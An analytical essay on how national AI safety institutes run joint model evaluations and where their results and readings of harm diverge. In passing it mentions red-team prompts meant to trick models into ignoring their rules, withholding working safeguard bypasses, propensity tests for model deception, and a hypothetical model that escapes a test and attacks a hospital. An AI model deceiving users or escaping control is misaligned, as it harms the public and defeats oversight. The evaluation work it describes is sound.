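| Joint test | Who took part | What they tested | Example of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One model on maths, reading and languages | 9.4 points between two institutes on the reading test |
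| Second | The other seven members, the United Kingdom and Singapore | Two models' safeguards in ten languages | People and an AI judge differed on 18.9% of Japanese answers |
| Third | The same nine | AI agents on data leaks, fraud and hacking | People and AI judges differed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on judge and language |

In the pilot, the three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. On school maths problems, Singapore first scored it at 89.9%, while the British and American scores were about 95% and 96%. The gap might have looked like a disagreement about the model, but the institutes compared their code and traced it to different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting answers. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

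The two teams' scores also differed on the reading test, though neither had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7% for the Americans, who told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, and 73.3% for the British, who gave it basic instructions. Which result is better depends on what the test is for. A government worried about skilled attackers would want to know what the model can do with expert prompting, while one worried about ordinary customers might prefer the simpler test. Governments that interpret safety differently could therefore get different scores even before they decide what score is acceptable.

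The choice of test can matter even more than the settings. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third exercise, in which institutes ran two models on two sets of hacking tasks. The choice of task set affected success more than anything else they examined, while changing the prompt or removing one of the models' tools had no significant effect. One model solved more than half of the easier set with a budget of 125,000 tokens (chunks of text that a model processes). On the harder set, both models barely reached 5% even with 150,000. An institute that used only the harder set might well have concluded that the models were harmless.

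### What counts as a harmful answer

The second exercise addressed the central problem, because people had to judge what the models said. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. An AI judge graded the answers, then human annotators graded them again.

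The AI judge and the annotator disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the plan. Two regulators could easily disagree in the same way while both saying they were protecting privacy.

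Whether an answer is judged harmful can also depend on national law. The Canadian institute annotated the Cantonese answers and judged them by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about breaching copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and Canadian copyright in the poem expired at the start of 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything harmful in Canada. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, complying with the same prompt could still assist an infringement.

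These results make it hard to tell how far the governments themselves disagreed. Each institute mostly graded its own languages, so a high failure rate in Japanese could mean that the model did worse in Japanese or the annotators were stricter. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. That suggests the annotators' views mattered less, but a better test would have several institutes grade the same answers without seeing each other's verdicts.

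Annotators had more trouble judging the agents. They disagreed about whether it is always unsafe to unblock a website, and whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some forced every case into "pass" or "fail", while others often chose "not applicable". Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on the criteria for such tasks beforehand. That would make the scores more consistent, but a government with strict privacy law might find it hard to accept the agreed answer on sharing patient data.

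### How safety dropped out of the names

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI's tests would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. CAISI would also investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing.

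Carvao (2025) argues that the American change shifted the focus from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. The list of risks supports this only in part, since it includes biological and chemical weapons, which are serious concerns. But both countries now give less attention to harms such as discrimination, which the EU's AI Act treats as a safety matter. Their readings seem to have moved closer to each other and further from the EU's.

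The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a way to keep up with the technology, and stresses that public trust will help people adopt AI. Britain became the network's coordinator. No member publicly attributed the new name to American discomfort with the word "safety", though the Trump administration had avoided the word for months.

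The network's first guide for outside testers, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, appeared in July 2026 and is much narrower than the plans of 2024. It covers tests that software can grade automatically, most of which measure what a model can do. Interpreting results, which the members had once hoped to approach jointly, is "not in scope". The guide also excludes tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

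The last exclusion matters most for AI alignment. A capability test can show that a model is able to deceive its users. A propensity test is needed to find out whether it tends to, and people must first decide what counts as deception. A government that expects models to praise its leaders and one that expects political neutrality might not agree on the definition.

NAAIMES gives a practical reason for the narrow scope, so it isn't proof that the members disagreed. New testing organisations will probably start with automated tests, and other topics may follow. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members plan to work on agents next. Still, at least one open question does involve readings. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) reports that members had not settled whether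 a test should start from a theory of how the thing measured could cause real harm. Such theories would differ between governments that fear different harms.

### Shared words and matching tables

Other partners have tried to agree on vocabulary before they test anything. The EU and the United States, through their Trade and Technology Council, published a joint list of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and an expanded edition in April 2024. Engineers on both sides can use it to check that they mean the same thing by technical terms. The list would not have helped countries A and B much, because both could define a harmful answer as one that makes serious injury more likely and still disagree about whether a particular answer does.

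Governments have also published crosswalks, which match each requirement in one country's framework to its nearest counterpart in another's. NIST and Singapore produced one in 2023 for the American AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify testing toolkit. Japan and the United States did the same in 2024 with Japan's guidelines for businesses. A company that has documented its tests for one country can use the crosswalk to see how much of the paperwork it can reuse in the other.

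A matched row means that two frameworks cover the same subject, but regulators may still require different evidence. If Singapore and the United States both require companies to test for bias, the row will match even if only one of them expects results for each ethnic group.

Older trade agreements suggest a way to handle this. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, approved laboratories on one side can test products such as telecommunications equipment against the other side's rules. The two sides don't need identical rules, because an American laboratory testing for the European market applies European ones. AI safety institutes could do something similar, with B's staff grading answers using A's instructions. B would not have to share A's view of poisons, though A would have to trust B's competence.

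### Who gets to see a model, and who can act

A country's access to unreleased models depends more on who trusts it than on how it interprets safety. In November 2024 the US and British AI safety institutes published results from testing the same Anthropic model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), so each relied on the other for some of the findings.

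According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an opinion article from a Washington think tank, Britain's institute was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess Claude Mythos in 2026. Within a week, the institute published a warning that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. The article credits the institute's early political support, money and skilled staff, and traces Britain's close partnership with Washington to the Five Eyes intelligence network. Kenya belongs to the same network of AI institutes as Britain, but sharing Britain's views on AI risk would not guarantee it access to the model.

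Secrecy also limits what partners can check. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends openness by default but would withhold questions about weapons and successful ways around a model's safeguards. It suggests that testers could send those workarounds securely to the model's developer or to government bodies such as the network's members, and give the public a description instead. This is sensible, but outsiders then have to take the result on trust. The United States has also used a classified process for some of its tests since June 2026, which makes trust harder even for allies without clearance.

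Even full disclosure leaves some uncertainty. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, but its true score on similar questions could plausibly be between 74% and 89%. If a partner tested the same model and got 87%, neither institute necessarily made an error, so partners should check the margin of error before arguing about values.

The last stage is action, where the institutes differ in legal power. Britain's institute found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped people develop biological weapons. CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before release, though the institute could not have ordered the fixes. The European Commission has more power, because the AI Act lets it require changes to a risky general-purpose model or restrict its sale. The same finding could therefore lead to a request from Britain's institute but a legal order from the Commission.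 NATO allies face a similar difficulty when one targeting program must run under several countries' rules.

### Readings, secrecy, money or elections?

A problem in joint work can look like a clash of values when it has another cause. The table lists six cases, with a judgement on each.

| What happened | Most likely cause | How much different readings mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Maths scores differed by six points | Software settings | Not at all |
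| Reading scores differed by nine points | Different amounts of prompting | Possibly a little |
| Annotators split over websites and patient data | No agreed idea of harm | A lot |
| A copyright prompt failed in Canada | National law | Somewhat |
| Only Britain among foreign bodies could assess Mythos | Trust, secrecy and resources | Very little |
| The United States was missing from two joint tests | Probably a change of government | Unclear |

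The United States is not among the participants listed for the second and third exercises, and its absence is the hardest to interpret. The network launched two weeks after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and Hersey (2024) was already asking what would become of the US institute in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*. A new view of safety would explain its absence, but so would a shortage of staff or leadership. The head of CAISI resigned in July 2026, about three months after his appointment, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026).

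The United States was still a member of the network, however, when the institutes met in Seoul in July 2026. American methods also shaped the joint work, even when American staff did not take part. The third exercise used American code for one of its sets of hacking tasks, and the network's guide repeatedly refers readers to a NIST document.

Money pledged at the founding meeting was less durable. The US government had promised $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, for safe and responsible AI in partner countries, as part of a package of more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, which puts that pledge in doubt. A partner that lost this funding would have to stop work even if it fully agreed with Washington.

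### Can partners agree on a measure but not the reason?

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) that countries can often work together without interpreting principles the same way. In their view, some apparent conflicts between East and West come from mistranslation and mistrust, and countries with real differences in values can still agree on practical measures. A religious state and a secular one might both ban a practice, one because scripture forbids it and the other because it injures people.

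Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a related case in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement". In such an agreement, people settle on a decision without settling the theory behind it, as when judges agree on who should win a case but not on why. Stix and Maas were writing about researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers, but the same reasoning could also apply to states.

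Tests for chemical weapons are a good example. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, found that a Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals as part of "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's executive order focused on how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than what they could already find online. American and Chinese testers could still ask a model the same question about nerve gas, and both would fail it if it gave a recipe.

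The objection is that such an agreement fails when the partners meet a case they hadn't planned for, because their verdicts then depend on their reasons. If a model repeats a paragraph about nerve gas from a school textbook, a tester who looks for forbidden content fails it, while one who looks for added danger passes it. If the model helps a chemist fix a faulty cooling system without mentioning any weapon, the verdicts are reversed. The partners could write both cases into the agreement, but they can't list every case in advance.

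Cooperation is also strained when a test delays one of a government's own companies. A government that adopted the test mainly to please its partners may then drop it, while one that shares their underlying fear has a reason to keep it.

The network's history supports parts of both arguments. Its members kept working together after the official reason changed from safety to trust and adoption, which suggests that they didn't need a fixed common purpose. But their agreement survived partly because it required less of them, since the guide they produced is about measuring models rather than deciding which ones are too dangerous.

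### Does safety work stop at the edge of a bloc?

The United States and China do some AI safety work together, which suggests that blocs do not control it. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and their governments held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026 Axios reported that, after a summit between their presidents, the two countries had agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel should work best for events that both governments would regard as dangerous, such as a model that breaks out of a test and attacks a hospital. It would be less useful if either side also reported political speech it disliked.

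Siddiqui and colleagues looked for such common ground in 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They marked every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, then rated how much the two countries' views overlapped.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
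| Moderate | Bias, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity and others | Outside audits, licensing, watermarks, model tests and others |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability and others |

They found more overlap on risks than on remedies. States may still be able to agree on measures without agreeing on reasons, but here the reasons were closer than the measures. This suggests that officials should not assume that agreeing on measures will be easy.

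The study is also somewhat out of date, since the researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on Biden's now-revoked executive order. They included papers from companies, whose views may differ from their governments'. Two researchers rated the overlap and settled disagreements by discussion, without calculating a measure of agreement such as kappa. The strong overlap on transparency may also be mostly due to how the term is defined, since China's rules give the state information that users don't get.

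Scientists from different blocs cooperate more easily than regulators do. For the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to an advisory panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report summarises research on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm, but does not recommend policies, so experts from rival countries could agree on the evidence without committing their governments to a threshold or a ban.

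Research ties are a broader test. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Counts of shared papers can mislead, because countries that publish a lot will share many papers with everyone. In 2021, France wrote 198 papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but papers with France made up about 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and only 5% of Italy's. The researchers therefore checked whether pairs of countries worked together more than they would in random networks where each country kept roughly its own number of links. They did the same for citations.

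By this measure, the United States and China have been drifting apart since the 2000s. The United Kingdom and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both and could act as bridges between them. India, Singapore, South Korea, Poland and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States.

These groups don't match the technology blocs of 2026. India, Singapore and South Korea signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains that November. Members of the network of institutes share a safety forum, but their research ties shifted in different directions, with Britain moving towards the United States, South Korea towards China, and Canada and Japan towards both.

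The number of papers that Americans and Chinese wrote together kept rising, so "drifting" here means that it rose more slowly than the growth of research in both countries would predict. The data on AI papers end in 2021, before the American chip controls of 2022, and cover AI research in general, so they can't show whether safety researchers in the two countries now work together more or less than other AI researchers do.

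### What a closed group adds and what it costs

The institutes' network meets only part of the definition of a bloc. Its members act together on tests, but they interpret the safety principle differently. They treat outsiders differently from members in one important way, since Canada's advice would let members see sensitive findings that others can't. But they publish much of their work, including the guide and the test questions from the second exercise, so a Chinese or Brazilian tester can use the same methods.

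A closed group has advantages for handling dangerous material. Someone who has found a reliable way to get bomb-making advice from a model should tell as few people as possible, and intelligence partners already have secure channels and vetted staff. A small group can also compare code and logs quickly. The pilot institutes corrected the maths score within about two months, which would have been much harder if they had suspected each other of hiding something.

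Different readings mostly harm safety work with countries outside the group. China makes some of the most widely used open models but is not a member. Members can download and test those models, but they can't easily ask the developers how they trained them or get a flaw fixed before release. A group that treats foreign models as a security threat may also struggle to persuade foreign developers that its tests are fair. If partners make safety work conditional on loyalty, as Washington has tried to do with supply chains in Pax Silica, countries such as Kazakhstan could lose access to warnings unrelated to chips.

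Rival groups may also develop competing tests. CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have all set up institutes since the network began, and warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping requirements. Some duplication is useful, because a second institute may catch what the first missed. It becomes wasteful when neither institute will accept the other's results and a company has to pay for the same test twice.

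Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, can imagine it warning China about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether to believe the warning, which would be easier if they had already seen how the institute grades harmful answers. Britain could show them this without revealing any dangerous questions.
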